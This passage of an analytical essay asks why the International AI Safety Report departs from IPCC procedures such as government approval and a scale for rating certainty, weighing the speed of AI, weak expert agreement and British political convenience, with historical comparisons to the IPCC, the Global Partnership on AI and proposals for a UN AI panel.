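Yet the argument is only partly about the speed of AI. The IPCC's deadlock would be a problem in any field, and it already is one in climate science, which changes slowly. Fast progress makes such a delay more harmful, though it doesn't cause it, because a report on AI that arrives a year late may be of little use.

### Which departures speed accounts for

The speed of AI best explains the Key Updates, since the IPCC has no quick way to publish an assessment of new research between its reports. It also explains why the International AI Safety Report has no multi-year cycle and, given the date of the Seoul summit, why the interim report had a lighter review. It partly explains why the report relies on preprints and company reports.

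The speed of AI does much less to explain the single Chair. One person can settle an argument faster than a committee, which is useful in the last days before publication, but two or three co-chairs could also settle it in an afternoon. The IPCC's working groups have co-chairs, and that is not why their schedules are long. The UN Panel has two co-chairs, and it presented a preliminary report 11 months after the General Assembly created it. A rule that the co-chairs decide by a fixed date, with one of them having the casting vote, would add almost no time.

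Some smaller departures have even less to do with speed. The team could publish reviewers' comments and its replies after the report is out, as the IPCC does, without delaying the report. The writers could declare their financial interests when they join. A procedure for correcting errors would begin only after publication. These things take staff time, and a small secretariat may not have much to spare, but that limit comes from a shortage of money and people rather than from the speed of AI.

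The hardest case is the approval of a short summary once a year. The second edition's executive summary is three pages long. The IPCC allows five to seven working days to approve a Synthesis Report, which can be sixty pages long. If the team sent governments its three pages four weeks ahead, the minimum the IPCC uses for Technical Papers, and delegates then met for a week, approval would take about five weeks. It would also involve far fewer governments than at the IPCC. The team could leave test scores and other figures that date quickly to the Key Updates, and ask governments to agree only on findings likely to last a year.

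The five-week estimate holds only if the delegates reach agreement, and recent experience gives little reason to count on that. They might spend the week on a sentence about open models and still not agree. But the founders could have provided for that, for example with a rule that the Chair publishes the draft summary under his own name if governments have not agreed by a certain day. The UN Environment Programme did much the same in 2025, though it had not planned to. With such a rule, a failed session would delay the Report by about five weeks and leave it without government approval, as it is now.

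## Does weaker scientific agreement explain them?

Experts agree much less about the risks of AI than about climate change, which might explain why the Report's founders left out government approval. On this view, governments have no consensus to approve, so an assessment can only record who disagrees about what. Somebody has to decide how to word that record, and the founders gave this job to the Chair.

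The explanation from weaker scientific agreement, like the one from speed, is an inference. Bengio has cited disagreement among experts to explain the Report's cautious wording, but not to explain its lack of a plenary. Governments also limited their nominees to an advisory role in November 2023, before anyone had drafted any disputed text.

### How the writers describe the disagreement

In the interim report of May 2024, Bengio wrote that a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged", so in many cases the writers would not offer confident views. In a note at the end, he added that the field was "far from having a consensus view" on many important questions. The contributors wrote jointly that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major", and Bengio kept that statement in the first full edition of January 2025.

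The wording was milder by February 2026, when Bengio and colleagues wrote that contributors "differ on some points" but share a belief in constructive and transparent scientific discussion. This is weak evidence that experts agreed more than before, because the second edition has a narrower scope and a different lead team, and still describes deep disagreements on several of its main subjects.

Loss of control is one of the deepest disagreements among experts. According to the second edition, some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think such catastrophes are implausible, because they expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The edition cites six works for the first view and four for the second. It attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems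 will be able to do, how they will behave, and how people will deploy them.

A minister can learn from this what evidence would help to settle the question, but not whether the experts are evenly divided or one side is a small minority. The writers refer to "some" and "others" without estimating how many people hold each view.

### How the IPCC rates certainty

Since 2010, IPCC authors have had a common vocabulary for findings of this kind. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks them to rate the evidence for each key finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and to rate the agreement as low, medium or high.

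The authors use these two judgements to choose a level of confidence, on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". They have no formula for this, so two teams could give different levels to the same evidence, but confidence should rise with more evidence and more agreement. "High confidence" means that the authors think a finding is well supported, and doesn't stand for 80% or any other probability.

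For probabilities, the authors use a separate set of words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors should normally use one of these words for an outcome only if they have high or very high confidence in the finding. They should not write "about as likely as not" when they don't know.

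The IPCC's vocabulary has well-known faults. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both*, notes that the IPCC had not updated it since 2010, although critics had complained that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its three scales were unclear. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the IPCC's language, describes two scales rather than three.

The vocabulary does not require experts to agree, however. Authors can state that the evidence is limited and agreement is low. If the processes behind an outcome are poorly understood or hard to measure, they should explain what the outcome depends on instead of assigning a confidence level. An IPCC author can therefore present a disputed finding to governments without pretending that it is settled. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* praises this practice for reflecting disagreement "without forcing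 artificial consensus".

Rishi Bommasani, who wrote that proposal, also helped write all three editions of the Report. He considers the Report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but he thinks its team should not try to build consensus as well, because the synthesis alone takes more than a hundred people many months. He would have researchers work towards agreement at a large AI conference, and the Report could then include the results. This is a practical reason for the Report to record disagreement without trying to resolve it, but it leaves open who should check the record.

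### What the Report uses instead

The Report has no such scale. It describes the evidence in ordinary prose, with phrases like "early evidence suggests", and most sections of the second edition list evidence gaps. Bengio and colleagues write, for example, that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks". In an IPCC report, "likely" would mean a probability of at least 66%. Readers of the Report have to guess how sure the writers are, and officials will probably guess differently depending on whether they are cautious or enthusiastic.

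For the second edition, the team added two more specific tools. The first is a set of four scenarios for 2030, which the OECD developed:

- **Progress stalls.** AI systems quickly do tasks that would take people hours, but they remain unreliable and need a lot of human support.
- **Progress slows.** They are useful assistants that can handle longer tasks but can't learn new skills well.
- **Progress continues.** They complete many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
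- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people at cognitive tasks and learn new skills as they work.

Each scenario has a precedent in another technology. The speed of passenger aircraft stalled after climbing quickly from 1930 to 1960, and DNA sequencing improved at an accelerating rate between 2000 and 2020.

The OECD's analysis treats all four scenarios as plausible and assigns them no probabilities. Bengio and colleagues add that there is "little expert consensus" about which is most likely. Withholding probabilities is honest, but the scenarios together cover almost everything that could happen, so a finance ministry can use them to test whether a plan would survive each outcome, but not to decide which outcome to fund preparations for first.

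The second tool is a set of forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from experts and experienced forecasters. In one of its studies, experts gave a 50% chance that by 2030 AI models would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In the median scenario, they expected AI to use 7.4% of American electricity by the end of 2030.

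Anyone can later check a forecast of this kind against what happened, which they can't do with a confidence level. But the Report includes forecasts for only a few questions, mostly about capabilities and resources. None of the figures above is an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which seems to be the question experts disagree on most.

### How far apart are the experts?

The second edition has one figure that compares two groups of forecasters. Participants in a pilot study estimated how likely it was that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction. In the IPCC's terms, the experts' answer is "unlikely" and the superforecasters' is "very unlikely".

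The forecasters' estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. The answer depends heavily on what people assume AI will be able to do, so new evidence about capabilities might narrow some of the disagreement. In the interim report, Bengio similarly traced disputes about large-scale risks to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks, and how well those measures would work.

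These medians show a gap between two groups, but not the spread of opinion within either. Bengio and colleagues do not report how many people took part or the range of their answers. A group with a median of 20% might have nearly everyone between 15% and 25%, or half its members close to zero and the rest above 40%. Policymakers would want to know which, because only the first group shares an estimate.

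This is a weakness in a publication that relies so much on describing disagreement. On its main disputed questions, the team could ask a broad sample of researchers for their estimates and publish the number who answered, the median and the range. A survey would put a number behind phrases like "some experts", though it would not show who was right, and its results would depend heavily on whom the team counted as an expert.

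### Agreement about the present, disagreement about the future

Experts do agree on a good deal, mostly about what AI can do now. In the interim report, Bengio described a "broad scientific consensus" that AI had progressed rapidly on many tasks, and a "broad consensus" that the systems of the day were not capable enough to cause a loss of control. He found no consensus on how likely the most serious risks were or when they might occur. The second edition has much the same pattern:

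| Subject | The present, as of February 2026 | Dispute about the future |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Large gains in mathematics, coding and autonomous work, with failures at some simple tasks | Whether progress by 2030 will stall, slow, continue or accelerate |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Whether it is implausible or could lead to human extinction |
| Labour market | No clear effect on overall employment, but signs of falling demand for some early-career workers | Whether new jobs will make up for those lost |

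There are disputes about the present too. Researchers have debated whether larger models are better at reasoning about causes. It is also hard to measure how much AI helps people at work. In one study cited in the second edition, experienced programmers believed AI was making them faster, but it slowed them down by 19% on complex tasks. On biological weapons, the writers find it difficult to say how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold back someone who has the information.

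Still, weak agreement is a poor reason for exempting the whole Report from government approval. Delegates could probably approve a sentence about falling demand for young writers more easily than one about extinction. But the sentences about present capabilities, on which experts agree most, go out of date fastest, so a summary for approval would have to cover some disputed subjects to stay useful for a year.

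That might be easier than it sounds, because a description of a disagreement can stay accurate longer than a test score. All three editions report that experts disagree about how plausible a loss of control is. Governments could have approved that statement in 2024, and it would still be true.

### Rating a claim about young workers

The writers could apply the IPCC's method to a claim about the present, such as "AI has reduced the employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to it." They would first have to make the claim precise by naming the countries, ages and period, and then lay out the evidence. The second edition cites American data in which employment in exposed jobs fell for younger workers after ChatGPT came out, while it held steady or rose for older ones. A British study found that firms with high exposure to AI had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions.

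Studies from Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment. They do not contradict the claim, because employment can fall among the young without the total changing. A more serious problem is that most studies measure "exposure" (how far AI could do or assist with the tasks in a job) rather than how much employers use it. Something other than AI might have reduced employment in the same jobs at the same time.

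A team might call this medium evidence with medium agreement and settle on medium confidence. Since the direction of the effect is clearer than its size, they would have to explain why they did not expect the opposite effect. They would not call the claim "likely", because that term normally requires high confidence. They would also explain in the chapter how they had weighed the evidence, which Mastrandrea and colleagues call a "traceable account".

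Another team might choose low confidence, but a reviewer could then see at which step the two teams disagreed, and challenge it. This is the main advantage over the second edition, which refers to "some signs of declining demand" for early-career workers. That wording is fair, but a reader can't compare it with the wording on cyberattacks or AI companions to see which finding the writers trust more.

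The IPCC's method would help less with assessing a future loss of control. Experts understand the processes involved too poorly for the writers to assign a confidence level, so they would probably have to print "limited evidence, low agreement". The Report's paragraph is more useful than that phrase because it explains why the two sides disagree, although IPCC authors would be expected to explain the disagreement too.

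A likelihood for loss of control would be even harder to justify. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and found no consensus on how best to model AI risks. Engineers can estimate the chance of a nuclear accident because they can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for an AI system that people use for almost anything. For catastrophic risks, Jackson and colleagues found few methods of assigning probabilities to scenarios, and that experts disagree about both how the scenarios would unfold and what numbers to use.

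One of these researchers, Malcolm Murray, also led a chapter of the second edition, so the Report's team was well placed to know how little support a probability would have. The team was probably right not to give one. But this reason applies only to the most speculative risks, and it does not explain why the team gave no confidence level for the claim about young workers.

### What governments approved in 1990

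The IPCC's early history is a good test of whether governments need settled science to approve a text. The IPCC was founded in 1988 and completed its first assessment in 1990, when scientists had not established that people were warming the climate. According to its summary on physical science, the warming so far was broadly consistent with climate models but also about as large as natural variability, and scientists were unlikely to detect a human effect unequivocally for at least another decade.

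Governments still had to agree to the summaries. According to the IPCC (1990) record of a Bureau meeting that February, each working group was to approve its report of about 200 pages and a summary of about 20 at a session in May or June, after which both would be final. A plenary in Sundsvall, Sweden, could discuss the summaries in August but revise only an overview of all the groups' findings.

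The approval may have been looser than it is today. The Bureau let each working group define its own process, and the Bureau's plan did not require going through the summaries line by line. Governments also had little time to prepare. The secretariat was due to send out the first drafts on 4 May, 19 days before the session on physical science. Governments now have at least eight weeks to comment on the final draft of a summary.

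The Bureau suggested that the physical science group might accept only changes with "a sound basis in published scientific literature". Such a rule would suit a subject with weak agreement particularly well. A delegate who disliked a sentence about AI and jobs would have to cite a published study to change it, much as a nominee has to persuade the Report's Chair today.

The plenary in August was more difficult. Kurosawa, an official of the Japan Meteorological Agency, writes in *Short report of the fourth plenary session* that about 250 delegates from 72 countries made slow progress because their countries' positions differed so much. By the last day, they had not considered much of the draft overview. They dropped its main text, kept the summary, and added material in line with the working groups' reports. The session closed at three in the morning, before delegates could discuss the IPCC's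 future work.

Disputed science does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The IPCC's *Overview* went beyond science and, according to its preface, "proposes lines of possible action", including factors on which countries might base negotiations. Delegates had good reason to argue over those whatever the state of the evidence. The Report makes no recommendations, so if governments had to approve it, they would have at least one less source of disagreement.

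Five years later, at the session in Madrid, delegates fought over the science itself. An account on the website of NCSE, an American science education organisation, describes hours of bargaining over a single sentence about the human influence on climate. Delegates had to decide how to describe the evidence, and whether it demonstrated, indicated or only suggested a human influence. They accepted "balance of evidence", the weaker phrase that Saudi Arabia preferred, and "suggests". They also argued over whether to call the influence "appreciable", as the first draft had.

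Governments approved IPCC texts about the human influence on climate before scientists could clearly detect that influence, and again while the evidence was still emerging. The IPCC had no common vocabulary for uncertainty at the time. It developed one later, partly because chapter teams in its first two assessments had each used their own terms. The strong version of the explanation, that governments can't approve a text until scientists agree, is therefore false.

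A weaker version of this explanation holds, because climate scientists in 1990 agreed on more of the basics than AI researchers do now. Even the sample page the Bureau gave authors as a layout guide reported carbon dioxide rising at every monitoring station, "without exception". Scientists disputed how much warming this would cause and when they would be able to detect it. AI experts disagree about whether loss of control could happen at all, and nobody has a measurement like the one for carbon dioxide that shows how close it is.

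### Why weak agreement also calls for more checks

Weak agreement makes approval harder mainly because authors have less to cite in defence of a sentence. If a delegate wanted to change "some experts" to "a few experts", the authors would have no count of experts to justify refusing. Delegates from another country might ask for "many experts", and the session could spend a morning on the choice. Delegates in Madrid bargained this way over a sentence that had much better measurements behind it.

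The same lack of agreement gives a chair more influence. Fair-minded chairs could produce very different reports from weak evidence, whereas almost any competent chair would write much the same thing when the evidence is strong. The second edition has eight pages on loss of control and five on the labour market. A chair who found extinction scenarios far-fetched might have reversed those figures and cited the sceptics first without breaking any rule. Bengio may have judged the balance well, but readers have no independent way to check.

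Weak scientific agreement is a reason to let the writers record disagreement and to make more than one person responsible for that record. The nominees' right to note their dissent helps little, because the most important disputes are among researchers.

Some of the IPCC's safeguards would suit this problem and don't require a plenary. Review editors could check whether each side of a dispute would recognise its own position in the text, and ensure that an annex describes any remaining differences. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own estimates before discussing a finding. The Report's writers could do this for loss of control in an afternoon and publish the range.

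The founders could also have appointed two co-chairs known to disagree about extreme risks. Two co-chairs would probably have taken longer to settle the wording than one Chair does, but a sentence they both accepted would have been better evidence of what the field agrees on.

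## Does political convenience explain them?

The Report may have its unusual design because that design let Britain set it up quickly with the governments it had already invited to Bletchley. Before a plenary can meet, governments have to negotiate who may attend, how delegates reach a decision, and who pays. An advisory panel needs little more than a letter asking each government to nominate a member. On this explanation, the founders left out government approval because arranging it would have taken too much diplomacy, whatever they thought of its merits.

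Choosing a design for political convenience does not imply bad faith. A convenient design can also be a good one, and a government that has promised a result within months has a fair reason to prefer it. This explanation differs from the one about the speed of AI because the pressure comes from the diplomatic calendar, so a host in a hurry would have taken the same shortcuts even in a field that hardly changed from year to year.

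### What Britain decided

Britain made most of the early decisions itself. Sunak proposed the Report only a week before the mandate of 2 November 2023. In the mandate, the UK government wrote that Britain, as host of the summit, had commissioned Bengio. It wrote in a press release the same day that countries had agreed he would lead the work, and in another summit paper that all those attending had "welcomed the UK's initiative". These statements are compatible if Britain picked a candidate and nobody objected. Even then, the process differed greatly from the IPCC's, in which governments elect the leadership.

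The summit's guest list also determined which governments got a seat on the advisory panel. Under the 2024 rules, the British secretariat led the panel's formation. The UK government holds the copyright in the first two publications, but this gives it little power, since anyone may reuse the second edition under an open licence. The Report has moved from the government's website to its own, but the second edition is still "Crown owned", and enquiries about it go to a British government address.

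The timing suited the summits too. The UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, a press release of 1 February 2024, scheduled the first findings for the Seoul summit and the second publication for the talks in France. The second full edition came out shortly before the summit in India. These dates gave each host something new to present, and nothing in the research made those months better than others.

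The second edition of the International AI Safety Report opens with forewords by two ministers, Kanishka Narayan of the United Kingdom and Ashwini Vaishnaw of India. Vaishnaw called responsible openness of AI models, fair access to computing power and data, and international cooperation "essential too". This comes close to a policy position, and the Report otherwise contains none. Governments can't approve the Report's text, but each minister had a page to write what he wanted.

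Convenience may also explain why a temporary arrangement has lasted. Britain promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term home for it, and was still doing so in February 2026. In 2024, Pouget and colleagues compared three possible hosts and found a drawback in each:

- **The network of national AI safety institutes** had relevant expertise, but most countries had no such institute, and those that did were mostly wealthy and friendly with one another.
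- **The OECD** had long experience of yearly expert reports, but was unlikely to include China as an equal partner.
- **The International Science Council**, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations, carried less political baggage, but often received its funding one project at a time.

Moving the secretariat would have required governments to agree on which drawback to accept. Leaving it in London required no agreement at all.

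### Who wrote the rules?

Pouget and colleagues write that the UK government "unilaterally established" the Report's procedures, but the government writes that the Chair and the advisory panel agreed on them.

The dates suggest that the panel had little chance to contribute to the rules. The UK government announced the panel's members and published the rules on the same day, 1 February 2024, and said that the members "will now set to work". If their work had not begun, they can hardly have negotiated 33 clauses. But officials may have sent the nominees a draft in January and treated a lack of objections as agreement. In that case, Pouget and colleagues would be right about who wrote the rules, and the government would be right that the panel accepted them.

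Neither account has much support. Pouget and colleagues cite no source for the word "unilaterally", and they caution that not every author agrees with every point in their paper. The UK government has an obvious interest in presenting the rules as a joint product, and it does not seem to have published a draft or a record of the discussion.

The answer matters less for the lack of government approval than for the details. The mandate had made the panel advisory three months earlier, so its members joined a body whose main limit was already fixed. If they had written the rules themselves, they might have added review editors or an error procedure, but they could not easily have turned themselves into a plenary.

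### The panel that Canada and France wanted

An earlier attempt shows what Britain avoided by not negotiating a new organisation. On 7 June 2018, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron issued the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (Government of Canada, 2018), which promoted a "human-centric" approach to AI grounded in human rights. The statement led to a plan for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Canada and France announced the panel's mandate that December at a G7 conference in Montréal, where France promoted it as "an IPCC of AI", according to Chivot's *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"*, which opposed the plan.

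Under the mandate published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the panel would become a "global point of reference" for research on AI and write assessments at its members' request. It would involve companies and civil society as well as scientists and governments, and would "guide AI policy development", which goes further than the IPCC's policy-neutral summaries. The mandate does not mention governments approving a text, so Canada and France too were drawing on the IPCC's reputation more than its procedures.

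The United States did not want to join the proposed body. In May 2019, the French digital minister Cédric O said in the Government of Canada's release *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) that France was still working to bring in other countries, "especially within the G7". By January 2020, six of the seven G7 countries supported the body, now renamed the Global Partnership on AI, according to WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*. O called this "a common consensus but for one country". Lynne Parker, the US deputy chief technology officer, told WIRED that the group "could be too heavy-handed" and would duplicate the OECD's work.

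The United States dropped its opposition and joined the group in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, said that a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope had persuaded it to join. He told the Associated Press that the Americans had worked hard to establish that the group would not set standards or make policy (*US Joins International AI Panel*, carried by Manufacturing Business Technology). He also wanted democracies to agree on principles to counter China.

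The Partnership started on 28 May 2020 with only the seven G7 countries, according to Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020). It launched more widely in June with 15 founding members, as the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* records. Pouget and colleagues date the launch to 2018, but that was the year of the original plan. They describe the Partnership's later work as research meant to bridge theory and practice, which is different from the work of an IPCC for AI. By 2024, the Partnership had been absorbed by the OECD, the organisation Parker had said it would duplicate.

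The Partnership took about two years to get from its first statement to its launch, while Britain took three months to get from the mandate to a panel with members and rules. This difference supports political convenience as an explanation. British officials had reason to know how slow the Partnership had been, since the United Kingdom was a founding member and the mandate names the Partnership as an initiative that the Report should complement.

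The precedent has limits, however. American officials objected to regulation and duplication, not to approving texts line by line. The Report's mandate rules out policy recommendations, which would have met the objection to regulation whether or not governments approved the text. No published document shows that anyone in London had the Partnership in mind when they decided that the panel would only advise.

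### What the American refusal changed

The United States took part in the Report from Bletchley onwards. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). Even so, the advisory panel's list still included the Department of Commerce's nominee that July.

TIME reported that by February 2026 the Trump administration had declined to sign off on the second edition. Bengio confirmed this and said that American officials had commented on earlier versions. He did not say why the administration had declined, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a request for comment.

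The United States had announced its withdrawal from the IPCC the month before, and it voted against the membership of the UN Panel days later, as Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports. It may also have disliked something in the text, but a government leaving or opposing so many international bodies probably did not need an objection to a particular chapter to act as it did.

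The Report contains nothing for a government to sign, as its disclaimer about governments' views confirms, so the United States' refusal was not a refusal to sign it. TIME nevertheless called the Report "intergovernmental" and wrote that 30 governments and international organisations had "cosigned" it. The PR Newswire press release for the second edition is more careful, describing the Report as "backed by" an advisory panel of nominees.

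Backing the Report therefore means nominating someone to the panel, being listed among the countries that did, and perhaps helping to publicise the findings. If a country withdraws its backing by taking its name off the list, readers can infer something about its attitude to the project, but not which findings it disputes. A footnote to an IPCC summary, such as Austria's on nuclear power, is much more informative.

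The United States also commented on drafts but did not put its name to the final report. No rule prevents this, and the comments may have improved the text. But it shows how little the advisory role commits a government to, since officials can try to change a draft without having to endorse the final version.

Their refusal could not stop publication because the rules don't require a minimum number of countries. The Chair had the final say, and Britain and Mila supplied the staff. The Report did not depend on Washington for writers either, because the Chair recruits individuals without needing their governments to nominate them. Nine of the second edition's 33 writers work at American universities.

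A British refusal would be much more serious. If the UK withdrew its staff and money, Mila's smaller team would have to find replacements before the next edition. The arrangement has survived one change of government so far. Sunak's Conservatives started the Report, and a Labour minister introduced the 2026 edition. Still, the Report could continue after losing almost any other member, but it depends heavily on the UK. That makes it look more like a national project with international advisers than like the IPCC.

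### What convenience does not explain

Britain took on some inconvenience to make the Report international. If it had only wanted a quick report, it could have followed the easier model of the Stern Review, an analysis of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. Pouget and colleagues cite the Stern Review as an outside report that influenced the UN's work without any formal coordination. Britain could have commissioned a similar review of AI without asking 30 governments and organisations for nominees, holding meetings for them or offering them space for their objections.

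Britain also gave up a power that a self-interested host might have kept. The Chair's final say applies to the British nominee as much as to any other country's, so British ministers have no formal right to change a sentence about, for example, the country's own AI companies. Britain did have informal means of influence through the staff it paid. The UK government says that neither industry nor government influenced the content of the first full edition, but outsiders cannot test that claim without seeing the comments.

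China's participation also counts against the explanation, at least in its more cynical form. Britain invited China, whereas a host that wanted easy agreement would have invited only its allies, as the G7 did when it built the Global Partnership. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and was still on the list in 2026. For at least part of that time, American and Chinese nominees sat on the same panel.

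But both facts also fit a subtler version of the explanation. Other governments would probably not have endorsed a text that British ministers could edit, so giving an independent scientist the final say made the project easier to join. It also protected the ministers, who could refer complaints about a finding to Bengio. The United States and China could sit on the panel together partly because neither had to agree to a sentence that the other wanted, as they would have had to in a plenary.

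Independence and convenience were therefore both reasons to give the Chair the final say, so that choice doesn't show whether the founders valued independent science or only wanted to avoid a negotiation. Evidence against the convenience explanation would have to come from a decision where the two favored different options.

### The politics behind the IPCC's design

The IPCC's founders also had political reasons for giving governments control, so its procedures are not a purely principled standard against which to judge the Report's. Agrawala's 1997 working paper, *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces the decision largely to a disagreement inside the US government. He had worked for one of the IPCC's working groups in 1994–95 and drew on conversations with several of the people involved.

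In 1985, scientists met in Villach, Austria, and concluded that the world could warm more in the next half-century or so than ever before in human history. They attended in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, wanted to follow up with a climate treaty like the ozone treaty he had just helped negotiate, and he wrote to the US Secretary of State to urge action.

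American agencies disagreed about how to answer him. The Department of Energy objected to relying on the Villach report because it was "not prepared by government officials". Agrawala suspects rivalry played a part, since the department was running its own climate assessment and competing with the organisers of Villach for the same scientists. The White House thought the evidence inconclusive and action expensive. The Environmental Protection Agency and the State Department were open to a treaty, but wanted governments to help resolve the scientific disputes first.

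The agencies compromised by recommending an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. The Department of Energy got its official experts, and the White House gained time. Those who favoured a treaty got a process that other countries might trust. The design also limited Tolba's influence, because the World Meteorological Organization would share control with his programme. The Organization's Executive Council asked for such a mechanism in 1987, and the IPCC held its first session in November 1988.

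*Origin and Design* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge book on the IPCC, supports much of this account. It describes American politics as apparently "a decisive factor" in the choice, and suggests that the United States wanted more control over any decision to act on climate change. An American official chaired the first working group on responses to warming, and the United States reportedly used that position to show that its domestic efforts were working and that further action was not urgent.

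Bert Bolin, who became the IPCC's first chairman, had a more principled reason for involving governments. He told a sceptical colleague that many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part. Government involvement therefore suited both Bolin, who wanted governments to believe the findings, and some American officials, who wanted to prevent anyone from acting on them too soon.

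The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which the IPCC displaced, resembled the Report more than the IPCC does. Three international organisations set it up in 1986, appointing two experts each. Bolin, one of the six, later told Agrawala that it had "no money and no muscle". It also had no clear mandate and did not have to report to governments, whose officials had little idea what it was doing.

The Report's founders avoided most of these faults while keeping the scientists in charge. They gave it a mandate from a summit, a paid secretariat and nominees who could tell their governments what to expect. They gave those governments no power over its priorities, a lack that Agrawala counts among the advisory group's weaknesses. It is still unclear whether advice is enough to keep governments interested, and the American withdrawal is not encouraging.

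The history of the IPCC also suggests that a founder's motive is a poor guide to the result. Government control let the White House delay, but Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations for the 1992 climate convention, thought that taking part in the IPCC had educated officials and made them more ready to negotiate. Similarly, even if Britain's motives in 2023 were entirely practical, we could infer little from them about whether the Report's design is good.

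The comparison with 1987 helps explain why governments accepted such a small role in 2023. In 1987, American officials faced the head of a UN programme who wanted a treaty that could affect the whole energy sector, so they had a strong reason to control the science behind it. The Bletchley mandate did not tie the Report to any negotiation, so governments had less to lose from a text they did not control, and Britain could offer them an advisory role with little risk that they would refuse.

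### Which documents would settle it?

Agrawala could say a good deal about motives because participants spoke to him and two others had already published an account. Even so, he describes much of the work between the decision of 1987 and the first session as "shrouded in mystery". The Report seems to have no comparable history yet. These are the papers its historian would need:

| Document | Evidence of convenience | Evidence of principle |
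|---|---|---|
| British officials' advice to ministers before Bletchley | A plenary would take too long to negotiate | Governments might weaken the findings |
| Letters between Britain and the invited governments | Some would not join if they had to approve a text | Some asked for approval, and Britain refused at the risk of losing them |
| Bengio's terms of appointment | Britain proposed the Chair's powers to meet the deadline | Bengio made the final say a condition of accepting |
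| Drafts of the rules and minutes of the panel's first meeting | Members received a finished text | Members considered approval and decided against it |

The advice to ministers would probably be the most useful, because it normally explains which options officials rejected and why. Anyone can request such papers under Britain's Freedom of Information Act, although the government can withhold them if their release might harm relations with other countries.

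The papers might well show that different people had different motives. Bengio has written that the UK's agreement to the writers' complete independence was important to him, which suggests that he, at least, cared about it as a principle. Sunak's speeches contain no similar argument against government approval. Sunak, who had a summit to host, and Bengio, who wanted independence, could have agreed on the same rules within a week without discussing their reasons.

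The founders' later conduct is also some evidence. After the Paris summit in February 2025, they had a year to prepare the next edition and no longer had to start from nothing. The second edition suggests that the Chair kept his final say, as we would expect if they valued independence. But Britain also kept the secretariat and published no revised rules on its page about the rules, which looks more like inertia.

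Political convenience would be tested harder as an explanation if the United States offered to return on condition that governments approve the executive summary. Accepting would be convenient for a host that wanted the leading AI power back on the list. If Britain and the Chair refused, they would be giving up US participation to keep governments from negotiating the text, and convenience could no longer explain their decision.

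## What did the United Nations choose for its own AI panel?

The UN Panel also publishes its reports without government approval, although the United Nations could have copied the IPCC much more easily than Britain could. Almost every government already has a seat in the General Assembly and diplomats in New York whose job is negotiating texts. If the Report's founders left out government approval only because they had no forum for it, that reason did not apply to the UN.

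### What researchers proposed

In August 2024, a month before governments agreed to create a panel, Pouget and colleagues proposed splitting the work between two reports. Their plan came from a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an AI governance group at Oxford. The UN would publish a broad report every few years, with governments as involved as they are at the IPCC. Independent scientists would write a yearly report on the risks of the most advanced systems, much like the one Britain had started.

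Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once. Many countries worry more about missing out on AI than about its dangers, and would lose interest in a report on risks alone. A broader report would keep them involved but give governments more to disagree about. Officials who help write a report are more likely to accept its findings, but they also slow it down and may dilute it. They warned against a purely scientific process at the UN because it might weaken the content on risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

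They conceded that a second IPCC might be too ambitious, because later bodies had not gained the same influence. As an alternative, they described IPBES, the UN-backed biodiversity platform. Its member governments settle the scope of each assessment and approve the summary, though usually in less detail than at the IPCC, according to Pouget and colleagues. It also forms working groups as needed and dissolves them afterwards.

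The UN's committee on the effects of atomic radiation, created in 1955, gives governments less control. Its member states appoint scientists, who review the drafts at yearly sessions and report to the General Assembly. Governments can comment through these scientists, but diplomats do not approve the text. Pouget and colleagues list radiation, climate and biodiversity among the fields where countries needed a shared understanding of the science before they could make progress. If they are right, a UN assessment can be useful without line-by-line approval.

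A third option came from Oxford in April 2025. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government should draft a yearly report. A council of 40 states would then consider it. Any state could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority.

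Under this rule, a country would need 26 allies to delete the sentence about young clerks in the earlier example. At the IPCC, it could hold out alone until the others offered a compromise. The council would also have to approve the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote, so 14 states together could still block it.

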